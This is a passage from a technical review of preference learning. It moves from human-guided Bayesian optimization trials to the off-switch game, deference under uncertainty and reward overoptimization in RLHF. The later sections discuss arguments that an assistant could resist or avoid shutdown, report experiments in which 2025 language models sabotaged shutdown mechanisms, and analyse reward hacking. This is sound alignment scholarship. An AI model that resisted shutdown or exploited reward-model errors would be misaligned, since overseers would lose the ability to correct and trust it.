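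Lin and colleagues report that about 10% of the answers were errors, but they do not explain how they identified errors or how many people took part. There is no true utility to check answers against, so the 10% figure depends on how they defined an error. One could ask some questions twice and count reversals. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, two answers to the same question disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. A 10% reversal rate would then mean that 5.3% of answers are wrong, whereas a 10% error rate would produce reversals 18% of the time.

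Another possible method is to count the answers that contradict the fitted utility function. This count would include correct answers that the model can't represent, such as those of someone who dislikes extremes when the model is a weighted sum, and would miss mistakes that the model had fitted. The 10% is therefore a reasonable setting for a simulation but a poor estimate of how often people misjudge their own preferences.

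### Trials in which people guided the search

Lin and colleagues report no search results from the pilot studies. The trials with reported search results involved physical objects. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, three operators tuned a food extruder. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) had people tune a quadcopter, a pendulum and a unicycle robot.

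| Task | People | Settings | Trials | Rival method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food extruder | 3 | 3 | 30 each | None, but a few attempts by hand afterwards | All were satisfied, and none did better by hand |
| Quadcopter backflip | 3 | 2 | 15 each | None | Each person ended with a different flip |
| Pendulum | 1 | 3 | 20 per method, in two versions | EUBO and random search | Fewer failed trials |
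| Unicycle robot | Apparently 1 | 4 | 20 per task, in two tasks | None | 15 usable comparisons per task |

Each new trial usually led to one comparison. The people saw or felt real results, but the optimizer had no model of the outcomes, so all four tasks are examples of preferential Bayesian optimization. Earlier methods for choosing an exoskeleton's walking gait, which Menn and colleagues cite as related work, are also examples. The Meta pilots are the only studies here in which people compared outcomes as such.

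#### The food extruder

The extruder turns powdered ingredients into a fibrous meat substitute. The operator changes the temperature, water feed and screw speed, waits 5 to 10 minutes for the new material to come through, and compares it with the previous sample before it cools. The settings for the first 15 trials came from a fixed plan, and the optimizer used the operator's answers to choose the rest.

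All three operators judged the final product good enough for the next stage of research. Each then made one to four attempts to find something better by any means they liked, and none preferred the new result. This is encouraging, but a fairer comparison would give an operator 30 trials of their own. It is also unclear whether the method saved time. Thirty samples take 2.5 to 5 hours to produce, and judging them takes about as long. A session could therefore last as long as tuning by hand, which may take a full working day.

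#### The robots

For the backflip, three lab members started from the same two timing settings. After 15 trials, one preferred a small flip, one a round flip and one a fast flip. This suggests the optimizer adapted to each person, but each did only one search, so some of the difference could be luck. Asking each of them to choose among all three final flips would have been a simple check.

People could also report a "crash", which meant either a real crash or a result they strongly disliked. The optimizer then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every successful one, so 12 successes and 3 crashes produce 36 comparisons. This is an easy way to steer the search away from bad settings, and it saves time because the median backflip trial took 75 seconds with a crash and 25 without. But the likelihood treats the 36 comparisons as independent, so a single mistaken report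 would count 12 times.

The pendulum experiment compared crash reports with ordinary EUBO and random search. The controller had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Without an added weight, 4 of 20 swing-ups failed with crash reports, 8 with EUBO and 9 with random search. With the weight, the counts were 6, 8 and 12, in the same order. Each count comes from one search, and one of the shared starting settings failed in one search but worked in another. Even if the trials were independent, a gap at least as large as 4 versus 8 would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The counts also measure only failures during the search, not the quality of the final controller.

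Random search finished its 20 trials in about 5 minutes, while the methods that used a person's answers took about 15. Random search could have run 60 trials in that time, although someone would still have had to pick the best one. When trials are this quick, a method that needs fewer of them may not be faster overall.

#### A realistic application with a simulated person

*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* adapts a self-driving car to a simulated passenger, a program that chooses whichever trajectory is closer to a model of one real driver's behaviour. The optimizer first ran 100 numerical evaluations against a model of many drivers. With these evaluations and no answers from the passenger, it did as well as a preference-only search did after 10 to 15 questions, which would have required 20 to 30 drives.

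The paper uses a simulated passenger because regret can't be calculated for a real one. But people may want to be driven differently from how they drive. If a real passenger prefers a gentler ride, a model based on drivers could start the search in the wrong place and lose some of the saving.

#### What the trials show about efficiency

The human studies support the claim that people can guide a search over two to four settings to a design they like in 15 to 30 trials. They don't show that this takes less time or fewer trials than a competent person would need when adjusting the settings by hand.

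None of these studies compares using the whole belief with using a point estimate either. The methods compared in the pendulum experiment differ in whether the optimizer uses crash reports or any answers at all, so even a clear win for one of them would not show whether the whole belief works better than a point estimate.

A simple version of the test proposed in the previous section would be practical if people compared outcomes on a screen. Each person would answer one set of questions, then choose between a result found with the whole belief and one found with a point estimate, without knowing which was which. The previous section suggested 150 runs. With one person per run and 15 minutes of questions each, the questions would take about 38 hours in total, compared with 750 to 1,500 hours for 150 sessions on the extruder.

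### Differences too small to notice

The extruder operators could also answer that they couldn't tell which sample was better. Each did so two to four times, or in about 7% to 13% of comparisons. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* models this by combining Luce's threshold with random noise. Let $d$ be the first option's utility minus the second's, $\gamma$ the just noticeable difference, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each perceived utility. Then

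$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{second}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

and "can't tell" has the remaining probability. The optimizer learns $\gamma$ from the answers. For the three operators, it estimated 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05.

Suppose $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.04 and the first option is better by 0.04. The decision-maker chooses the better option 50% of the time, answers "can't tell" 42% of the time, and chooses the worse option 8% of the time. If she had to choose, she would pick the worse option 24% of the time. Allowing "can't tell" therefore prevents two-thirds of her mistakes, but it also reduces her correct choices from 76% to 50%.

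The "can't tell" answer also affects which designs are worth trying. An answer carries little information if the difference is far below or far above the threshold $\gamma$, so the optimizer tends to choose designs that differ from the previous one by about $\gamma$. In simulations, a version that recorded "can't tell" but ignored the threshold when choosing designs had roughly twice the regret on one test function. That version also used a different acquisition function, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

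In the main simulations, between 10% and 34% of random pairs were too close to call, depending on the test function. The method with a learned threshold had the lowest average regret on all seven functions. But in the same paper, EUBO, which accepts only a definite preference, did better when every comparison was clear and fell behind once about 10% of random pairs were too close to call.

The operators couldn't tell at close to that rate, so real people may be near the point where the extra answer starts to help. The rates are not quite comparable, because the operators judged pairs from a planned search rather than random pairs. The simulated people also followed the method's own model of how people answer, which favours the method.

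### Order, memory and fatigue

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* does not model how the order in which people experience the options affects their choices. This could seriously distort the preferences learned on the extruder, where the newer sample always comes second. Suppose all the samples are equally good, but the operator prefers the newer one 60% of the time because it is fresher. Under the probit likelihood, each sample then seems better than the one before by 0.25 standard deviations of the noise in the difference. After ten samples, the last seems better than the first by 2.3 standard deviations, so the model would predict that the operator prefers it 99% of the time.

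The error would be smaller if the search returned to earlier settings, since the same setting can't be both better and worse than itself. When the outcomes are shown on a screen, the simple remedy is to randomise the positions of the two outcomes, so that the bias adds noise but doesn't favour later designs.

Comparing each new trial with the best one so far avoids a long chain of comparisons, but the person has to remember the best one. This was hard for the driver of the unicycle robot, so Menn and colleagues allowed reruns of the best settings. In both tasks, only 15 of the 20 trials in the budget produced a new comparison.

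The alternative is to compare each trial with the previous one, which is easier to remember. In Menn and colleagues' simulations with crash reports, this raised the share of crashes from 11% to 17% and slightly worsened the final design. The simulated people had perfect memory, so these results don't include the benefit of an easier comparison.

Fatigue could make later answers less reliable, but Lin and colleagues give only one average error rate for the pilots. An average of 10% could reflect a rise from 5% at the start of a session to 15% at the end. The answer "A over B" multiplies the odds that A is really better by 19 at a 5% error rate, but by only 5.7 at 15%. An optimizer set to 10% throughout would multiply them by 9 each time, giving too little weight to early answers and too much to late ones. This would be a particular problem for EUBO, which tends to select good, similar options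 for comparison late in the search.

Tastes can also change during a search, especially if the person is still learning what is possible. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example starts with $w = 0.6$ and says she prefers A to B. After she sees more outcomes, her $w$ falls to 0.4 and she says she prefers B to A. Under a flat error rate, the two answers cancel as if one were a mistake, even though the second accurately reflects what she wants now. One could give older answers less weight, but this would waste information if her tastes were stable.

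Researchers can test for all of these effects by repeating a few early questions at the end, with the options in the opposite order. A general rise in reversals would suggest fatigue. A shift towards whichever option comes second would suggest an order effect, and a consistent shift towards one attribute would suggest a change of taste.

### Options the person can't have

People in the robot and extruder trials judged only results that the machine had produced. Lin and colleagues' method can also show people predicted outcomes, some of which may be unattainable. Yang and colleagues show people entire hypothetical curves.

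The standard models assume that seeing a hypothetical outcome has no effect on what a person values. In the running example, C is worth 0.55 to the decision-maker whether or not she has seen the hypothetical outcome (0.75, 0.75). A real patient who has seen it may be disappointed with C and regard the search as a failure. She might also judge later options by how far they fall short of that outcome, which would change her answers as well as her satisfaction.

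Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to see either predicted outcomes or only observed ones, then offering everyone the same final menu. If the first group was less satisfied, the optimizer would have to balance that lower satisfaction against the benefit of more informative questions. Restricting questions to outcomes that seem achievable, as EUBO does in Lin and colleagues' method, should reduce the problem. Early in the search, though, the optimizer has too little data about what is achievable to avoid it entirely.

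### Options the person can't rank

An extruder operator may be unable to choose between two samples because one is too gummy and the other is not fibrous enough. The threshold model treats this indecision as evidence that the samples have nearly the same utility, but the operator may have no single utility function that ranks them.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing a person to choose between options she cannot compare makes her look noisy even if she is fully rational. They assume that she has two utility functions, $U_1$ and $U_2$. She chooses an option if both functions favour it, but cannot compare the options if the functions disagree. When she has to choose anyway, she combines the functions as $wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$, drawing a new $w$ each time from a beta distribution with mean $t$ and strength $s$. The larger $s$ is, the less $w$ varies.

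Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the first option's advantage over the second under each utility function. For large $s$, the beta distribution is close to a normal one, and the probability that she chooses the first option is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}}.$$

This looks like the probit likelihood, with her average utility function in the numerator. But the noise in the denominator depends on the pair and is larger when the two functions disagree.

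In the running example, let $U_1$ be the first attribute and $U_2$ the second, with $t = 0.55$ and $s = 20$. The first option in each of these pairs is better by 0.10 on average:

| Pair | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | How often she chooses the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) or B (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 33% |
| A (1, 0) or (0.45, 0.45) | 0.55 | −0.45 | 18% |
| C (0.55, 0.55) or (0.45, 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |

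An ordinary probit model with constant noise predicts the same error rate for all three pairs. If it fits her average error rate, it underestimates her error rate on the first pair and overestimates it on the third. Lin and colleagues' single figure of 10% isn't enough to distinguish the two accounts, but separate reversal rates for different kinds of pair could be.

#### Why a belief over utility functions is not enough

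The belief about utility doesn't represent the possibility that the decision-maker has no ranking of A and B. Every function in the belief ranks them, unless they are exactly tied. Spreading probability over functions that favour A and functions that favour B therefore represents only the optimizer's uncertainty about a ranking she is assumed to have.

The difference affects the search because her answer to "A or B?" predicts what she will want later much better if $w$ is fixed but unknown than if she draws a new $w$ each time. In the second case, after many forced answers, the belief would settle near her average of $w = 0.55$, and the optimizer would treat her reversals as errors. B would then be worth 0.45, less than A or C, so its EI-UU would be zero once either of them was on the menu, even though B is the best option under one of her two utility functions.

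Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting the decision-maker say that she can't rank a pair, and by learning several utility functions together. In their model, she prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. The optimizer still uses a probability distribution, but over sets of utility functions instead of single functions. In a simulation with one adjustable setting, 100 choices were enough to recover two utility functions, up to changes that don't affect how each function ranks the options.

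With more than two options, the optimizer also needs a rule for which ones to keep. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules. Under the first, the optimizer keeps every option that is best under at least one utility function, so it keeps A and B and drops C. Under the second, it drops an option only if a single alternative beats it under every function, so it keeps C as well. A patient who might want a compromise would be better off with the second rule, although it usually leaves her with more options.

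The remedy has drawbacks. Several functions are harder to learn than one, and an answer of "I can't rank these" guides the optimizer less than a choice would. The patient must also take one treatment in the end, so the remedy may only postpone the difficult choice until she sees the final menu. That could still be an improvement, because she would choose once, among real options, instead of having the optimizer infer her choice from a series of arbitrary answers. The next section discusses Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion about when AI systems should defer to people.

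Their argument rests on theory and simulation, so it remains open how often real people face incomparable options. One test is to improve one of the options and ask again. Suppose the decision-maker can't choose between A and B. If she finds them about equally good, with $w$ near 0.5, then improving A to (1.5, 0) raises its value to 0.75, and she should now choose A. If she instead has two separate utility functions, B is still better under the second, so she still can't rank them. The extruder operators would be good candidates for this test, since their "can't tell" answers may well include both kinds.

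## The same choice in AI assistants and language-model training

An AI assistant that acts for someone faces the same choice as the patient's optimizer. It can rely on one estimate of her utility function or keep its whole belief about that function, and the choice affects whether it has any reason to let her overrule it. Developers of language models face this choice too. They usually fit a single function to people's comparisons and then train the model to score well on it.

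### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot considering one action. It can carry out the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it doesn't know how much she would like the action. Switching off has a utility of 0.

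*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel. Its probability distribution for her utility from the hotel is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, she approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

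The assistant offers Alice a menu of two options, the hotel and no hotel, when it asks her whether to book. The earlier inequality for menus implies that the assistant never loses by asking if Alice makes no mistakes, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the booking could be either good or bad for her. The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If Alice's utility from the hotel is uniform between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

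Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes, mostly in close calls. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action with utility $U$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The first is the benefit it gets because her decisions depend on what she wants. A confident robot with an erratic supervisor therefore has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

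In their analysis, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty would make it wait more often, which might seem safer, but with too much it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

### An assistant that learns from comparisons

In the original game, the robot's belief is given. Benavoli and colleagues have the assistant learn it from the person's pairwise comparisons, using a Gaussian process and the probit likelihood. The assistant then considers a new act as an alternative to the status quo. In their example, an assistant helps a shop employee decide how to handle a refund request. The assistant can carry out the new act, do nothing, or defer to the employee, who picks whichever option seems better at that moment.

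Their Proposition 1 covers four cases:

- If the person makes no mistakes and the assistant is certain of her utilities, deferring is as good as the assistant's best alternative.
- If she makes mistakes and the assistant is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she makes no mistakes and the assistant is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If she makes mistakes and the assistant is uncertain, deferring is optimal when its expected utility is at least as high as that of acting and of doing nothing.

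Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the expected utilities of the new act and the status quo, $v$ the variance of the difference between their utilities, and $s$ the standard deviation of the error in each utility as she perceives it. With $q = \sqrt{v + 2s^2}$ and $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, deferring is worth

$$\mu_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{q}\right) + \mu_0\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{q}\right) + \frac{v}{q}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{q}\right).$$

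If she makes no mistakes, $s = 0$ and this is the EUBO of the two options.

Suppose the new act has an expected utility of 0.50 and the status quo has 0, so acting is worth 0.50. The table shows what deferring is worth.

| Assistant's belief | Person makes no mistakes | Noise of 1 in each perceived utility |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Independent variance of 1 on each utility | 0.85 | 0.69 |

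An assistant that is certain the new act is good treats every rejection as a mistake. It expects the noisy person to approve the act 64% of the time, so it values deferring to her at $0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.32$, less than the 0.5 it expects from acting. An assistant that is uncertain whether the act is good expects her to approve only 60% of the time, but many of her rejections would be for good reasons, so deferring is worth more than acting.

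In this case the assistant stops deferring once the variance on each utility falls below about 0.42 or the person's noise rises above about 2.3. Anything that makes the person look noisier therefore weakens the assistant's reason to defer, including forcing her to choose between options she can't rank.

Deferring beats acting by 0.19 here, so the assistant should act without asking if the burden of answering outweighs that gain. An assistant that is certain of her preferences should never ask if answering is any burden to her, even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep her supervisory role shouldn't penalize the assistant for asking.

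They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and gave these to four assistants. The first assistant used only the most probable utility function. The others approximated the whole belief by Laplace's approximation, expectation propagation or sampling from the skew Gaussian process. The first assistant never deferred, while the other three did and made similar decisions to one another.

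The simulated person was noisy, so the point-estimate assistant's behaviour follows from the proposition. The simulation does suggest that a crude approximation of the belief is enough to restore deference, but it counts decisions, not the utility the person gained or lost from them.

Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reason not to estimate utility with neural networks that give only a single prediction. That conclusion depends on the assistant maximizing expected utility when it decides whether to defer. A developer could instead program it to ask before any irreversible step, whatever it believes.

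### Objections to deference from uncertainty

If the person makes no mistakes, the result is true almost by definition. The assistant's payoff is her utility, and she always picks the option with the higher utility, so the assistant can't do better than let her pick. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. It is more informative to ask how much she can err before the argument fails.

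Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer may be enough to make asking the worse choice. Suppose the assistant is fairly confident about the hotel, with Alice's utility uniform between −10 and 90, and her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$. Asking then has an expected utility of $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, compared with 40 for booking without asking, so the assistant should book without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. People can easily mislead an assistant that often, by misspeaking or by deceiving themselves about what they want.

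But the threshold depends heavily on the kind of errors Alice makes. With a flat error rate, she would reject a hotel worth 90 to her as often as one worth 1. If her errors follow the logistic model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, asking remains better until she gets almost 8% of such decisions wrong, because most of her mistakes are about hotels she barely likes or dislikes.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from them. An assistant that could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself would always be willing to listen, since it could ignore her. At an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

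#### A wrong model of what the person wants

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if the assistant's utility model contains a programming error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In the example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The assistant doesn't know which. With probability 0.1, its model also has a sign error, so that it values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

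A faulty assistant always takes the risky action, because both of its possible values exceed 1. The disaster therefore happens 5% of the time and causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the assistant can ever gain. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the assistant is uncertain only between two wrong values, and nothing the person says can lead it to the right one.

If the designers program the assistant to obey a shutdown command whatever it believes, the person can get an average utility of 0.9 by telling it to take the safe action and shutting it down if it disobeys. However, a faulty assistant may find a way to avoid situations in which the command works. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose that the utility model itself rank obeying a shutdown instruction above everything else, so that no gain on the task could outweigh it.

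Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, but the same failure occurs when the optimizer's prior excludes the patient's true weights. This failure matters more for shutdown, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of Benavoli and colleagues' analysis, assumes that the person and the assistant both know the correct prior, but acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice.

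#### Fully updated deference

Even an assistant with a correct belief has less reason to defer as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the assistant would do better to avoid shutdown, learn everything it can about what people want by watching them, and then act on that. It would then have nothing left to learn from being switched off. An assistant that foresaw this might resist shutdown from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as an attempt by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization, to convince Russell's centre at Berkeley that the centre's approach to AI safety won't work.

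Trying to prevent this by making the assistant believe that it can't learn her utilities by observation would undermine its reason for deferring. It defers because it thinks her choices reflect her utilities, and if they do, it can learn her utilities by watching her choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which her decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

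If the assistant learns her true utilities, she loses little when it stops asking. But if its model is wrong in a way that no evidence can correct, it becomes confident in the wrong goal and stops asking just when she needs to intervene. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's. It hardly applies to the patient's optimizer, because the patient chooses from the menu at the end whether or not the optimizer assigns any value to asking her.

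These arguments concern idealized agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those experiments show that models can resist shutdown, but not that uncertainty about utilities would prevent it.

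### Reward models and overoptimization

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers use the answers to fit a *reward model*, usually a single neural network that gives each response a score $r(y)$ and predicts choices with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For a given prompt, the ideal result of this training is a model that writes response $y$ with probability proportional to

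$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes the response 22,000 times as likely.

This is the point-estimate approach. If a reward model predicts a 60% chance that people prefer one response, that figure reflects variation in their answers, not uncertainty about their utility function. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that earlier methods sometimes model uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward, but discard it when training the policy, the system the reward is meant to guide.

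*Overoptimization* happens when further training raises the score but lowers the quality that people actually care about. Suppose a response of $\ell$ hundred words has a true utility of $4\ell - \ell^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The comparisons cover only responses of up to 100 words, where longer is always better, and the reward model fits a straight line, $3\ell$. Training then makes responses longer and longer:

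| Length in words | Reward model's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 4 |
| 400 | 12 | 0 |
| 500 | 15 | −5 |

The wrong reward model is useful at first, because longer responses really are better. Later it becomes harmful, but this doesn't show in the score. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this pattern in 2022 by using a stronger reward model in place of people. As training went on, the two models' scores diverged.

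A correct belief about utility would not produce this pattern. Under such a belief, a response's average utility is the true utility one should expect given the answers, even for the highest-scoring response. A gap that reliably widens with training is therefore a sign that the reward model is wrong, not merely uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise treats reward hacking, the broader problem of exploiting errors in the reward, as decision-making with a misspecified model.

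### Ensembles and caution

Researchers have tried to reduce overoptimization by training several reward models and penalizing responses on which the models disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the last two rules could substantially reduce overoptimization, particularly when some of the comparisons were wrong.

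Averaging over a belief doesn't by itself justify this caution. If training uses a fixed set of answers and each user gets one response, the average utility function is all that matters. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the cautious rules from a different assumption. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price for moving away from the belief. With $K$ reward models, the resulting score is

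$$\tilde r(y) = -\beta \log\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i(y)/\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ now sets that price. When $\beta$ is very large, this becomes the average score, and when $\beta$ is close to zero, it becomes the lowest. If the belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score one response 1 and the other two score it −1, while all ten score another response 0.3. The table shows the first response's score under each rule.

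| Rule | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hahami and colleagues' full formula | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Average minus variance divided by $2\beta$ | 0.24 | −2.96 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The disputed response has the higher average score, but every cautious rule ranks the rival first. At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance rule gives the disputed response a score far below that of any of the ten models, because the models' scores form two clusters and are far from normally distributed. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the typical error in the variance is about 71%.

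The larger problem is that reward models can give similar scores that are all wrong. In the response-length example, ten models trained on the same short responses might all fit nearly the same straight line. They would all give a 500-word response an excellent score, and no rule for combining their scores would correct the error. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can fail in the same ways. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes similar evidence from Gleave and Irving in 2022. The disagreement among their reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors, partly because all of the models started from the same language model.

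Ensembles also take more compute to train and run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. A less demanding method keeps one network and puts a probability distribution only on its last layer, which gives a mean and variance for each response in a single pass. But this variance, too, can miss errors in the layers below.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Uncertainty can also help developers decide what to ask people, though the early evidence for this was poor. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 version of RLHF selected the comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, but this worsened performance on some tasks. Gleave and Irving found that this method did no better than choosing comparisons at random.

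More recent results are better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on comparisons from a simulated person, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their method trains its own reward model, and updates both it and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts. An ensemble of small networks on top of this reward model tracks its uncertainty, which the method uses to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

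The tenfold saving can't be attributed to uncertainty alone, because ordinary RLHF in this comparison collected all its answers about the original model's responses, whereas the new method kept asking about the current model's. In the example of response length, the new method would start asking about 300-word responses once the model wrote them, and people's answers would correct the straight line. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance seen in earlier versions. Their prediction of a thousandfold saving with a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

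*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat training on fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the comparisons. Two of its methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. EUBO would seldom choose such a pair, because the answer is predictable. But here the model also trains on the chosen and rejected responses, so a clear contrast between them is useful.

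#### Joining preferential Bayesian optimization to RLHF

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combine the two fields. They replace the Gaussian process of preferential Bayesian optimization with a neural reward model and apply Laplace's approximation only to its last layer, about 512 parameters in their language model. The computation therefore doesn't grow with the cube of the number of comparisons. To choose a pair, the method draws a reward function from the belief and takes the best response under it. It then picks a rival by weighing the rival's strength and the uncertainty of the comparison's outcome. A setting $\alpha$ controls the balance, with $\alpha = 1$ using only the rival's strength.

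On a standard test function with two settings, the new method's final error was 44% lower than that of preferential Bayesian optimization, averaged over five runs. With ten settings, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the new method completed all 4,000. One patient would answer far fewer than 650 comparisons, so this advantage matters for RLHF but not for her.

They also tested the method on a small language model (70 million parameters), using another reward model in place of people. The table shows how often the fitted reward model correctly predicted held-out preferences.

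| Comparisons used for training | Runs | Ordinary RLHF | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.7% ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 63.5% ($\alpha = 1$) |

All five values of $\alpha$ beat ordinary RLHF in both experiments, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is uncertain because the table reports the best of five versions and the larger experiment has only one run. Ordinary RLHF also did slightly worse with more data, which suggests a lot of random variation. With 3,500 comparisons, the best version ignored uncertainty when picking the second response but still drew the first from the belief. Cercola and colleagues did not test whether the better reward model led to better responses.

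### Where the analogy with black-box search breaks

RLHF resembles the patient's search in that people's preferences are unknown, comparisons reveal them gradually, and the system then searches for something that scores well. The same likelihoods and many of the same rules for choosing questions apply. But a language model can write another response in seconds, and Asghari and colleagues' online method generates sixteen for each prompt while asking about only two. EI-UU reduces the number of demanding trials, which is of little use when trials take so little effort. People also usually judge the response itself, as in preferential Bayesian optimization, so there is no separate outcome to model.

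Training also searches much harder than the patient's optimizer. It adjusts billions of parameters to raise the reward model's score, and the resulting model can produce responses far from any that people have compared. The patient's optimizer tries perhaps 80 treatments, observes what each one does, and lets her reject the bad ones at the end. A user of a language model normally gets one response.

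This difference can reverse the effect of uncertainty. Expected improvement can favour an uncertain design with a poor predicted value, because the optimizer can discard it if it turns out badly. If the system had to deliver that design untested, the person would be worse off on average, and a cautious rule would penalize the design further for its uncertainty. A response of uncertain quality can therefore be worth asking people about during training even when it would be a bad one to give to a user.

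Finally, a reward model usually combines the answers of many people. If 60% of them prefer short responses and 40% prefer long ones, the Bradley-Terry likelihood treats the minority's answers as noise, and collecting more answers makes the reward model more certain about a preference that many users don't share. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to the patient's problem because it starts with a general belief and updates it from a few examples of what someone wants, without retraining the network.
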